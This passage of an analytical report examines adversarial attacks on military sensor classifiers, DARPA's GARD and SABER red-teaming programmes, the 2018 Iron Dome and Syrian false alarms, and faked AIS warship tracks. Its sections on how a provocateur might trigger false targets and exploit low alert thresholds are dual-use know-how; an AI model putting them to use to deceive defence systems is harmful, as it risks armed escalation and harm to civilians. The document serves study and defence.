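Attackers can try to design a single pattern that works across many sizes, angles and lighting conditions. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, published more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places so that researchers could test whether such patterns work under natural variation. They also found that software could flag the patches effectively without knowing the attack in advance. The attack in *PHANTOM* remained effective in different weather and light. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns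 can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that plain black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Most road hazards are tens of metres from the camera, and RAND's patches had an effect at roughly the same range, but air defence works at much longer ranges.

### Noise between sender and sensor

A tailored change works only if it survives transmission to the sensor. RAND's researchers tested this with speech, as an example of intercepted communications. They altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", though a listener would notice no difference. When they sent recordings over a radio link, static prevented the software from transcribing even the unaltered ones. The test therefore showed that the transcription was fragile, but it provided little evidence about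 whether the attack would survive transmission.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues cite a later, more successful attack on speaker recognition, which worked in 70% to 100% of tests through the air and in 34% to 68% of transfer tests. These tests usually took place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Still, they thought this was the one area where adversarial attacks might be approaching practical use.

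### Several sensors and a track over time

A printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect radar, and in 2022 RAND's researchers expected that combining sensors would defeat most attacks. They also warned that software can combine sensors badly. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of earlier movement. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Nobody had tampered with the car, and the error resembled a missed detection, so the accident is evidence about processing and classification. It led the team to recommend software that keeps tracking an object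 when its label changes.

The rule for combining sensors also affects the balance between misses and false alarms. If a single sensor can raise an alert, hiding an object is difficult, but an attacker has to deceive only one sensor to create a false target. Requiring the sensors to agree makes false targets harder to create but real objects easier to hide.

Researchers now directly attack systems that combine sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts one sensor's data, leaves the other's intact and measures how the combined result degrades. One of its radar attacks adds "ghost targets", points that match no real object. The researchers insert these points directly into the data, so the experiment tests how the software reacts, but not whether a transmitter could produce the same points.

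Tracking over time is another obstacle. The RAND team calculated that a patch that fooled the software in 99% of video frames would still leave a vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to follow it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but successive frames look almost alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

The same assumption matters when an attacker creates a false target. Suppose a radar system reports an object only after detecting it on five consecutive sweeps, and a manipulation produces a false detection on half of all sweeps. If the sweeps are independent, the chance of five false detections in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the manipulation works either on all five sweeps or on none, the chance is 50%. The false object would also have to move like a missile, which a pattern painted on the ground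 cannot do.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tests attacks on software that tracks several objects through a video. Its physical attacks are simulations of sound and electromagnetic interference acting on a camera, with settings that match measurements on real cameras.

### Decoys and jamming

Even if an attacker overcomes these obstacles, a simpler method may achieve the same result. RAND's researchers compared the two approaches on software that identifies speakers. The software was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings and 70% of the time after a tailored attack. Its accuracy fell to 56% when they added static and to 32% when they reduced the sampling rate, which discards part of the recording. The comparison put the tailored attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it for transcription software. However, the tailored attack was much harder to tell from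 normal speech, while the crude changes left patterns that a defender could learn to recognise.

Radar reflectors are also cheap. When the team simulated placing one on each vehicle in a set of SAR images, the software's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After retraining on images with reflectors, the software scored 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which may lead the defender to send a camera. This is bad for someone who is hiding but may be what someone with a decoy wants.

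Transmitters can go further and add noise or false information anywhere in a SAR image, if the operator can track the radar accurately. Because this can fool people as well as software, RAND's researchers saw no point in using a transmitter to add noise that fools only the software. The argument is even stronger when the aim is to provoke a response, because an officer who checks an image altered to fool only the software may see nothing threatening. A good decoy or false echo looks like a threat to the officer too, and it works without any knowledge of the classifier.

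Jamming is less suitable for this purpose because it mostly hides objects behind noise and alerts the crew that someone is interfering. In a crisis, however, the crew might take the interference itself for the start of an attack.

### How little of the evidence concerns false targets

The public research on military sensors is mainly about hiding targets from detection. RAND's study is only about hiding, and it mentions false alarms chiefly as a way to waste reviewers' time until they stop trusting the software. It does not consider an attacker who wants the reviewers to believe a false alarm. The drone test accidentally produced something close to a false target. At 100 feet, the patches made two of the three models detect the Jeep as two separate objects, though a real vehicle was present.

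Some radar research does record false alarms. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that its attack on software that searches SAR images for objects sometimes makes the software miss the object, sometimes lowers its confidence in a detection, and sometimes makes it report many objects that do not exist. A burst of false detections would disrupt an analyst's work, but it might look more like a fault than an attack.

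The clearest false-target experiments come from research on self-driving cars. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that look like ordinary road surface to people but make a camera system report objects that are not there. Other researchers have aimed laser pulses at lidar sensors to alter the points they record. This work supports the second link of the chain by showing that a classifier can make the kind of error a provocateur needs. But a car may have to brake for any solid object ahead, whereas an air-defence crew expects a threat to have a plausible speed, course and origin. None of the experiments described here produced a false missile or aircraft on a working military system.

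### A state with time and one good chance

RAND's conclusion depends partly on who the attacker is. Alhajjar (2022) argues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that military systems will face opponents with the time and ability to prepare such attacks. Armed forces also want to send robots into the areas most dangerous to soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. Such an enemy could steal a model, capture a drone that carries one or train a substitute. Even a poor substitute might be enough for an attack, going by RAND's figures.

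Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an attack works only once if the defender notices it, because developers can easily retrain the software on that example. This is a serious weakness for someone hiding an asset under camouflage that has to last for months, but it hardly matters to a provocateur who needs only one false alarm. The team's reason for setting network attacks aside is also weaker for a provocateur, because an intruder who wants a believable false alarm has good reason to leave the rest of the system working.

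If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice the attempts would not be independent, because each failure might give the defenders an example to learn from and make the crew more sceptical. A provocateur also needs the success to come during a crisis, and may not be able to rehearse on the real system without giving the method away. A low success rate therefore does not rule out a successful provocation, but the calculation does not show that one is likely.

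### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked on defences. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the programme was meant to develop ones that worked against broad categories of attack. About fifteen partners, many of them universities, produced a library of attacks and defences, the APRICOT photographs and training material. They also built Armory, a testbed where researchers can test a defence against known attacks in different scenarios (DARPA, 2021).

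DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office as GARD ended. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences. But Bruce Draper, who managed it, said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems* that he did not expect any one defence to remain perfect forever. The public products help developers measure robustness, but they include no figures for a military system in use.

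The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is about attack. DARPA is less sure than RAND how dangerous these attacks are. The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks therefore "remain largely unknown". The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve and leaves open whether attacks in the field would reach it.

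To find out, SABER is to assemble a red team, a group that plays the adversary, to attack real systems under realistic conditions. The team will not receive passwords or model parameters in advance, and it may use printed patterns, hacking or electronic interference. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that research had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors and data links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must take several sensors into account and that the tests will include a human supervisor's decisions.

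The plan has two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

*ARTE* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the target system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that depend on the exercise. With equal weights of one third, an attack that halves performance at the maximum time and cost scores 1.2. If the team then halves the time and cost, the score rises to 2.0, although the attack does no more damage. This 67% improvement would exceed the 40% DARPA wants by the end of each exercise. A high score could therefore mean a quicker or cheaper attack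 rather than a more powerful one, which fits RAND's point that cost matters.

Neither exercise directly counts false targets. The first might still produce some evidence about them, because a vehicle could slow down for an obstacle that does not exist. The programme does not cover missile warning or air defence.

In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that the defence company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million SABER contract. If the programme's 24 months began with that award, the first exercise would end in about February 2027 and the programme in early 2028. No SABER results appear to be public as of December 2026. DARPA must approve any publication and attendees at the exercises need security clearance, so the absence of published results does not indicate whether the attacks have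 worked.

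## Two false alarms that launched missiles: Israel and Syria, 2018

Unlike the experiments described so far, the false alarm in Israel on 25 March 2018 was accidental and involved a working air-defence system, Iron Dome, which Israel has used against short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar tracks a rocket, its software predicts where the rocket will land, and it normally holds fire if the rocket is heading for open ground. That night Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, was holding a large military exercise. Iron Dome mistook machine-gun fire for rockets, and its crews launched interceptors.

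The border was already tense. According to iNFOnews, Israel had bombed a Hamas position early that morning, after four Palestinians broke through the border fence and tried to burn a military engineering vehicle. Hamas was also urging Gazans to march towards the fence the following Friday.

### Forty minutes on the Gaza border

News reports from the time give this sequence:

- Sunday morning: Hamas's armed wing began its exercise. It had announced the drill in advance, for the first time since taking over Gaza in 2007, according to The Forward's *Iron Dome Misfires After Code Red Missile Alerts Activated In Southern Israel*.
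- About 22:30: Sirens sounded across southern Israel and Iron Dome fired. The time comes from The Jewish Chronicle's *Systems malfunction thought to have triggered multiple missile launch towards Gaza* (2018), which has the most detailed account of the first hour.
- The next few minutes: Local councils announced that Iron Dome had intercepted every rocket, as Ynet's *Iron Dome kicks into action after mistaking bullets for rockets* reported. Israeli tanks began firing at Hamas targets, and fighter jets took off for a heavier strike.
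- Shortly afterwards: Israeli analysts saw that every explosion in the sky was an interceptor destroying itself after finding no target. Sources in Gaza denied any rocket launch.
- About 23:10: The army announced that nobody had fired rockets from Gaza.
- About 00:30: News came out that a tank had hit two observation posts in northern Gaza, according to Ynet's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*.
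- Monday: Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters that the system had been too sensitive but that nobody had made a mistake.

The clock times are approximate, since Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, puts the launches shortly before midnight. The number of interceptors is also uncertain, though most reports give about ten. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* gives eleven in its headline, but the salvos it describes from video add up to twelve, and Gross gives about twenty. At the usual estimate of $50,000 each, the launches cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

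### Why the tanks fired

The timing of the tank fire suggests that the false alarm was its real cause, although the army said it was responding to machine-gun fire into Israel (Siryoti, 2018, *Hamas machine-gun fire into Israel triggers Iron Dome interceptors*). The Jewish Chronicle reported that the tanks fired before officials noticed the mistake. Residents of Beit Hanoun, in northern Gaza, said that two tank shells landed at about the same time as the interceptors went up, according to Arab News' *Israeli interceptors deployed against machine gun fire, not rockets* (2018). *Several rockets fired from Gaza on southern Israel* (2018), a news-agency bulletin in the St. Louis Jewish Light that still treated the rockets as real, reported that the army had retaliated "immediately". The same agency's later story in The Forward describes the shelling as retaliation "for the believed missile attack".

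The army attacked Hamas positions in response to both rockets and gunfire, so the choice of target does not help settle the question. In February, it attacked a Hamas observation post after a real rocket landed in Israel. In May, tanks fired at Hamas positions after someone in Gaza shot at soldiers, as SpaceWar's *Israel targets Hamas positions after Gaza gunfire* (2018) reported.

Israeli officials' accounts of the gunfire also differed. That night, an army spokesman spoke of machine-gun fire "in Gaza". The next day, Haimovich told reporters that Hamas had fired several heavy machine-gun rounds at Israeli territory, according to Israel National News. Gross suggests the army may have wrongly believed that the exercise was aimed at Israel. A false rocket alarm would have encouraged that belief, so the two explanations may overlap. Most likely, the tanks fired because of the supposed rockets,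 and the gunfire was the only justification left once the rockets turned out not to exist. This remains an inference without access to the order to fire.

### Five seconds to decide

Haimovich insisted that there had been "neither a human nor technical error". Ahronheim (2018) reported in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* that, according to Haimovich, the system had detected an object flying towards the Israeli community of Zikim that "acted like a ballistic missile in every way". The air force had made the system more sensitive because of protests planned for the coming weeks. This led to "over-sensitivity", and the crew had five seconds to decide.

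A person therefore approved the launch, but five seconds is hardly enough time to question a radar track. Another senior officer told Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, that the system reacts to an object's trajectory. Bullets fired upwards also fly in an arc, and this arc was apparently close enough to a rocket's for the system to react.

Defence sources doubted this account and told The Jewish Chronicle that another sensor had probably malfunctioned. The War Zone also found the official explanation odd and suggested that the army might be keeping quiet about a weakness in the system. If a sensor did fail, the incident reveals less about the risks of a sensitive setting, but it still shows how quickly a false alarm can lead to the use of force.

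Critics called the launches wasteful. Haimovich replied that protecting civilians came first and that cost played no part in the decision. But Haimovich also told Ynet that crews would intercept some threats in quiet times that they would let through in an emergency, and Gross quotes the commander as saying that the air force "tries to find a balance" between sensitivity and false alarms. Gross adds that if a sensitive setting causes too many false sirens, residents may stop running for shelter.

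### When to fire at a doubtful target

A short calculation shows when a sensitive setting makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real threat, *C* the cost of a false launch and *M* the cost of a miss. Launching is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Launching is the cheaper choice when:

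(1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*)

Suppose that a miss, which causes deaths and damage, is 50 times as bad as a false launch, which wastes interceptors. The threshold for launching is then a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, that the threat is real. Just above it, nearly 98% of launches would be at nothing, but firing would still do less harm on average than holding fire. Elkan (2001) gave the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

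The calculation assumes that an interceptor always stops a real rocket. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, roughly the rate that Iron Dome's supporters claim, a launch prevents 90% of *M* on average, and the threshold rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The cost of a false launch, *C*, affects the threshold much more. If a false launch could start a round of fighting, making *C* 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17%. Taken literally, Haimovich's claim that cost played no part would make *C* zero, and the crew should then fire at anything with the slightest chance of being a rocket. But the willingness to let some threats through in an emergency implies that *C* is above zero, presumably because interceptors are scarcer in a war. When Haimovich explained the setting, he mentioned danger to civilians, damage to property and the price of interceptors, but not escalation.

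That omission is defensible for the interceptors alone, which exploded in the air and posed very little threat to Hamas, although some Palestinians said parts of them fell inside Gaza. The tank shells were more dangerous, and they could not protect anyone from rockets already in flight, so waiting would have done little harm. If waiting does 1 unit of harm when the attack is real and shelling by mistake does 10, the tanks should fire only when the probability of a real attack is above 10/11, or about 91%. An alert good enough to justify an interceptor may therefore be far too weak to justify retaliation. Waiting half an hour would have made a great difference here, because the army knew within forty minutes that there had been no rockets.

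The rule also depends on *p* being accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold cannot guarantee a given error rate when a model is overconfident, and it discusses letting the model pass doubtful cases to a person. Passing cases to a person would not help much with a five-second deadline, but it could work well for a decision to retaliate.

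### How a low threshold helps a provocateur

A low threshold makes it easier to cause a false alarm on purpose. Under the rule above, a launch makes sense only when the odds of a real threat exceed *C* to *M*. That threshold is 1 to 50 with the first set of values and 1 to 5 when escalation is included.

Suppose a harmless track normally has odds of about 1 to 1,000 of being a threat, a figure that depends partly on how rare real attacks are. A provocateur would have to make the system raise those odds about 20-fold to reach 1 to 50, or 200-fold to reach 1 to 5. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, this means shifting each input by 0.03 to pass the lower threshold and by 0.053 to pass the higher one. Counting the harm from escalation therefore also makes the system harder to provoke.

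Most theory about setting thresholds against an adversary deals with one who wants to avoid an alert. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) explains that a low threshold forces a hidden intruder to hold back. A low threshold has the opposite effect on a provocateur, who wants to cause an alert. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) comes closer to the provocateur's case with a mathematical model of an attacker who can interfere whether or not there is something to detect.

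One possible defence is to make the threshold unpredictable. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) analyses a defender who periodically picks a threshold at random to balance false alarms against the damage from undetected attacks. This might also frustrate a provocateur, who could no longer be sure that a weak signal would trigger an alarm. But if a randomly high threshold caused the system to miss a real attack, an air force would struggle to justify that to the town under fire.

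Gunfire has caused false alarms on this border more than once. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reported that shooting inside Gaza that November led Iron Dome to launch a single interceptor, after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive. The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms ‘unnecessarily’ sound in Sderot, border towns* reported that by February 2023, stray and intentional machine-gun fire had set off rocket sirens near Gaza many times. Anyone who wanted to set off an alarm could have learned from the news that gunfire sometimes does so. But "intentional" refers to the shooting, and none of these reports shows that a gunman was trying to deceive the radar.

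The army has defended later launches in similar terms. When Iron Dome fired over Ashkelon during a false alarm in March 2021, the army said that the crews had acted "in accordance with the policy" (The Jewish Press, 2021). In February 2023, crews fired two interceptors at a drone that may not have existed, and an inquiry again found that they had followed protocol (Fabian, 2023, *IDF defends use of Iron Dome after walking back claim*). The next day, machine-gun fire from Gaza set off the sirens, but Iron Dome did not fire. Sirens can therefore sound without an interceptor being launched, which fits the idea that each response needs its own threshold.

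### Syria's retracted attack

Three weeks after the Israeli incident, Syrian air defences fired at an attack that, according to the Syrian military, never happened. Syria had good reason to expect an attack. On 9 April, an air strike hit the T4 air base near Homs and killed several Iranians, and an Israeli official later confirmed Israel was responsible. On 14 April, the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian government sites in response to a suspected chemical attack.

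Early on 17 April, Syrian state television announced that air defences had shot down missiles aimed at Shayrat, another air base near Homs. It also showed a picture of a missile that it said the defences had intercepted. The television station of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group allied with the Syrian government, reported six missiles aimed at Shayrat and three at Dumair, an air base near Damascus, according to Middle East Eye's *False alarm set off Syrian air defences*.

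Hours later, the military withdrew the story. A military source told the state news agency that there had been no external attack and that a false alarm about intruders in Syrian airspace had set off the sirens and "the firing of several missiles" (DW, *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack*, 2018).

According to Gulf Times' *Syria says false alarm set off its air defences*, an anonymous commander in the military alliance supporting the government then told Reuters that Israel and the United States had carried out "a joint electronic attack" on the Syrian radar system and that Russian experts had dealt with the problem. If this is true, deliberate manipulation made a real air-defence system fire at nothing.

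Good evidence exists only for the launches. The Syrian military admitted them, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, reported explosions and flashes over Homs and near Damascus without identifying the cause, according to Arab News' *False alarm sets of Assad's regime air defense system* (2018). The military said no attack took place, but it had just announced one. The claim of an electronic attack comes from a single unnamed commander on one side of the war, who gave no technical details. The claim suited that side because it blamed an embarrassing mistake on enemy aggression.

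The US and Israeli replies do not disprove the claim. The Pentagon denied any US military activity in the area. An Israeli military spokesman refused to comment when Reuters asked about a missile attack, and The Times of Israel's *Syrian officer* quotes a spokesman as "not aware of such an incident". Israel rarely acknowledged its operations in Syria.

The War Zone's *Conflicting Claims Swirl As Israel Continues Air War Against Iranian Interests* (2018) considers other explanations. Israel may really have bombed something, in which case the story of an electronic attack let Syria condemn Israel while claiming that its own bases were undamaged. Or Israel may have interfered with the radar to cover a reconnaissance flight or test new equipment, and the launches were a side effect. According to the article, Israel is unlikely to have gone to such trouble without a further purpose.

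It also recalls reports that Israel used a program called Suter to mislead Syrian radars in 2007, before it bombed a secret nuclear reactor. Israel has never confirmed using Suter. If the reports are right, the operation was an evasion attack. It would show that Israel could interfere with Syrian air defences, but not that it could, or wished to, make them fire at a false target.

A simpler explanation is that nervous crews fired at a false track, which a technical fault could have produced. After two attacks in about a week, they had good reason to treat a doubtful track as a missile, just as Israel's air force had made Iron Dome more sensitive before the protests. No direct evidence supports this explanation either, but it fits the military's statement and does not require a secret operation. It is therefore the most likely explanation, though the public evidence cannot rule out the others.

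### Why neither incident grew

The Israeli incident is the better evidence of how a false alarm leads to force, because its trigger was unplanned and both the error and the response are well documented. It supports the second and third links of the chain, since a working system reported a nonexistent threat and the military fired, probably across a border as well as into the air. The Syrian incident supports the third link if there was no attack. The only evidence it provides for the first link, deliberate interference with the input, is an allegation.

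The other side did not respond with force in either case. The simplest explanation is that nobody died. The UN humanitarian office's *Protection of Civilians Report* (OCHA, 2018) recorded no casualties from Israeli air strikes and tank shells in Gaza during that fortnight, and Syria's missiles apparently hit nothing that belonged to another state. A shell that killed several Hamas fighters would have been much harder to dismiss, and whether one did so depended partly on where it landed.

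The adversaries also knew things that the crews did not. Hamas knew that it had not fired rockets at Israel, and its spokesman said so on Twitter the same night, according to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *News of Terrorism and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2018). In Syria, the first official reports named no attacker, so there was nobody in particular to punish before the retraction, although Syrians could easily guess the suspects.

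Israel's quick correction helped too. Its intelligence services believed that Hamas did not want a major escalation, which gave analysts a reason to doubt an alarm about a large salvo. The jets had already taken off, but there is no report that they bombed Gaza in response.

Waiting was also fairly safe. Hamas could not destroy Israel's armed forces in a surprise attack, so Israeli commanders had no need to strike before they understood what had happened. In terms of Schelling's game, the gain from surprise was small and the pressure to shoot first was therefore weak. Two states that each feared losing their main weapons in the first minutes of an attack would be less able to wait.

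Politics also discouraged escalation. Hamas's spokesman warned that the group would "not stand handcuffed" against aggression, but Hamas had planned its mass protest for that Friday and had little to gain from a battle over a mistake. Hezbollah had said that it would not open a new front against Israel from Lebanon. According to Israel Hayom's *Pro-Assad commander blames Israel, US for Syrian air defense misfire* (2018), its deputy leader expected Iran to retaliate for the Iranians killed at T4, not for the false alarm. The much greater violence on the Gaza border that spring came with the protests, and Israeli forces killed about 60 Palestinians on one day in May.

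## Faked positions of warships, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 and 2021, public tracking sites showed warships in places where they had never been, including waters that Russia claims. Somebody clearly created these false positions on purpose, whereas nobody tampered with the Israeli radar in 2018 and the claim of tampering in Syria remains unproved. The false tracks are good evidence that an outsider can put false military movements into a widely used surveillance system. There is no public sign that any armed force acted on them.

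### Three ways to fake a position

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) helps ships avoid collisions. A unit on board takes the ship's position from satellite navigation, usually GPS, and broadcasts it by radio with the ship's course, speed and identification number. Most large vessels on international voyages must use AIS. The messages normally contain nothing that proves who sent them. Nearby ships, satellites and shore stations receive them. Shore stations can typically receive messages from ships up to about 60 miles away. Many stations pass the messages to shared databases, and websites such as MarineTraffic display them publicly.

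A false position can enter this system at three points:

- A false broadcast is a real radio message with untrue contents. The crew may send a wrong position, or an outsider may transmit in another ship's name. Nearby ships receive it too.
- A false satellite-navigation signal deceives the ship's own receiver, so an honest crew broadcasts a wrong position. GeoGarage (2025) describes the typical result as a cluster of ships that seem to share one position, often on land.
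- An inserted track goes straight into the database as made-up data. No radio message exists, so crews in the area see nothing unusual.

A single voyage can involve both outside interference and faking by the ship's own operators, so an observer who blames one party for every false position may be wrong. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) traced the tanker Skipper in July 2025. For about half an hour, outside interference made the ship seem to circle at an Iranian oil terminal. A few hours later, its operators probably began faking its position, and a satellite radar image showed no ship where the 333-metre tanker was reporting itself to be.

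### Bergman's search for false tracks

The warship investigation began with a Swedish newspaper story. On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS messages showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found a pattern that distinguished these messages from genuine ones, then searched a global database for it. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, he found nearly 100 naval vessels with suspect tracks between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021.

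Bergman checked the tracks against images from two European satellites, one with radar and one with an optical camera. For 15 ships from seven countries, images covered the suspect positions at the right time, and none showed a ship there. When the same ships' messages looked normal, a vessel was visible every time, which makes it unlikely that the satellites had missed the ships.

One of the 15 was the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen. A radar image from September 2020 shows empty sea at the ship's supposed position, but clearly shows two nearby fishing boats about a third of its length. The ship's false track entered the Baltic on 23 September, and four days later its genuine signal came from the coast of Virginia. Another set of tracks showed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth off Ireland with five other warships. The satellite image shows none of the six ships, which were in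 port elsewhere according to photographs and news reports.

The other 80 or so ships are only suspected cases, often because no satellite passed at the right moment. They include the destroyer USS Roosevelt, which had the most provocative track, four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. Apart from the data pattern, the best evidence that this track was fake is that such a visit would probably have made the news. The search may also have missed fakes made in a different way.

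How the tracks got into the databases is also uncertain. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, suggested a false broadcast. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021), he called it easy to "gin up a fake AIS signal" and transmit it around the Black Sea. Bergman's data fit better with someone feeding false positions into the databases without a broadcast. The suspect positions came only from shore stations, never from satellites, and an antenna in Poland supposedly picked up one position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Someone had already shown that false positions could be inserted this way by feeding those of imaginary yachts, from an online sailing game, into a public AIS site. But several stations, some of them close to the supposed positions, reported the false warships, so a single corrupted station cannot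 explain everything.

### HMS Defender's two voyages

On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odessa, Ukraine, and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Bateman reported in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odessa, roughly 300 kilometres away.

Days later, on 23 June, Defender did sail past Crimea. It went about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile limit, in waters that Russia claims and most other countries regard as Ukrainian. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Britain denied this, though a BBC reporter on board described harassment by Russian jets and coastguard vessels.

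There is no evidence that the fake voyage influenced Russia's reaction to the real one. Defender's actual presence in the disputed waters is enough to explain the confrontation. The ship was broadcasting its true position at the time. Bergman argues that without this broadcast, a false track could easily have shown the ship closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively, and Britain would have found it harder to prove that the ship was only passing through.

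Suspicion fell on Russia, though no public evidence identifies the culprit. Anders Puck Nielsen, a naval analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, told Bateman that the fake voyage might be a message to the crews that someone knew their plans. Humphreys said in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *AIS Spoofing in Contested Waters* (2021) that the data fitted a pattern of Russian disinformation, but added, "I can't say for sure who's doing this". The targets lend some support to the suspicion of Russia, since 11 ships from NATO and allied countries seemed to enter Russian or disputed waters. However, suspect tracks also showed two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. A Russian author might have added those two as cover, or somebody else might have made all the tracks.

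### Why nobody opened fire

The most likely reason is that navies do not rely on AIS to find warships. Military vessels are exempt from the requirement to broadcast AIS and often do not, so navies need radar, patrols and other intelligence to locate them. Russian forces around Sevastopol are very unlikely to have believed that a destroyer was approaching when none was there. If the track existed only in databases, AIS receivers on nearby Russian ships would not have shown it. This explanation is an inference, because Russia has not published what its commanders saw.

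Global Fishing Watch worries less about a deceived commander than about a government using a false story to justify an attack. This could happen even if no detection system registered the false track as real. The government may know that the track is false, in which case the war that followed would not be inadvertent escalation.

### Interference in the Baltic

Since then, interference at sea has become routine, though much of it seems to have another purpose. In the Baltic, false satellite-navigation signals from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad increase during Ukrainian long-range strikes, according to Grosswald's *Russian GPS-Spoofing Infrastructure in Kaliningrad Expands 12X*, which suggests that Russia is trying to stop drones. Walsroder Zeitung's *GPS-Störungen auf der Ostsee nehmen zu* reported that ferry captains between Germany and Denmark repeatedly lost reliable GPS in September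 and October 2026, while Russian warships patrolled nearby. The Russian navy is suspected of causing the interference, and one of its frigates apparently carries new drone-jamming equipment.

Two more waves of GPS jamming came in November. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reported that a Danish naval officer put most of the blame for the one over Stockholm on Russia, while another analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker. A Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, in Finland, and land from another direction.

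heise's *Russian shadow fleet* describes how thousands of faked vessels appeared on Baltic tracking maps within minutes one November, apparently in 2025. They included supposed warships and ships scrapped years earlier. Such a crude fake is unlikely to convince anyone of an attack, but it could hide a plausible track among the absurd ones or lead analysts to ignore the map.

Reactions have been cautious. The German Marshall Fund's *Sabre-Rattling in the Baltic Sea* reports that Finland and Estonia warned ships about the interference in 2025 and that European ministers asked the European Commission for countermeasures. In November 2026, a German police boat followed the Russian frigate that carried the jamming equipment. Woody's *On ‘NATO's lake,’ Nordic allies worry about escalation with Russia* (2026) describes the allies' problem as countering Russian behaviour without adding to the tension.

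The more dangerous effect may be on drones. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* reported in May 2026 that false signals were sending Ukrainian drones towards Finland and the Baltic states. An air-defence crew there would see a real drone in its airspace. Every sensor would confirm the drone's presence, leaving only its purpose in doubt. Checking whether the drone exists would not expose the manipulation, because this is neither a false target nor an evasion attack.

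### A phantom tanker at a real blockade

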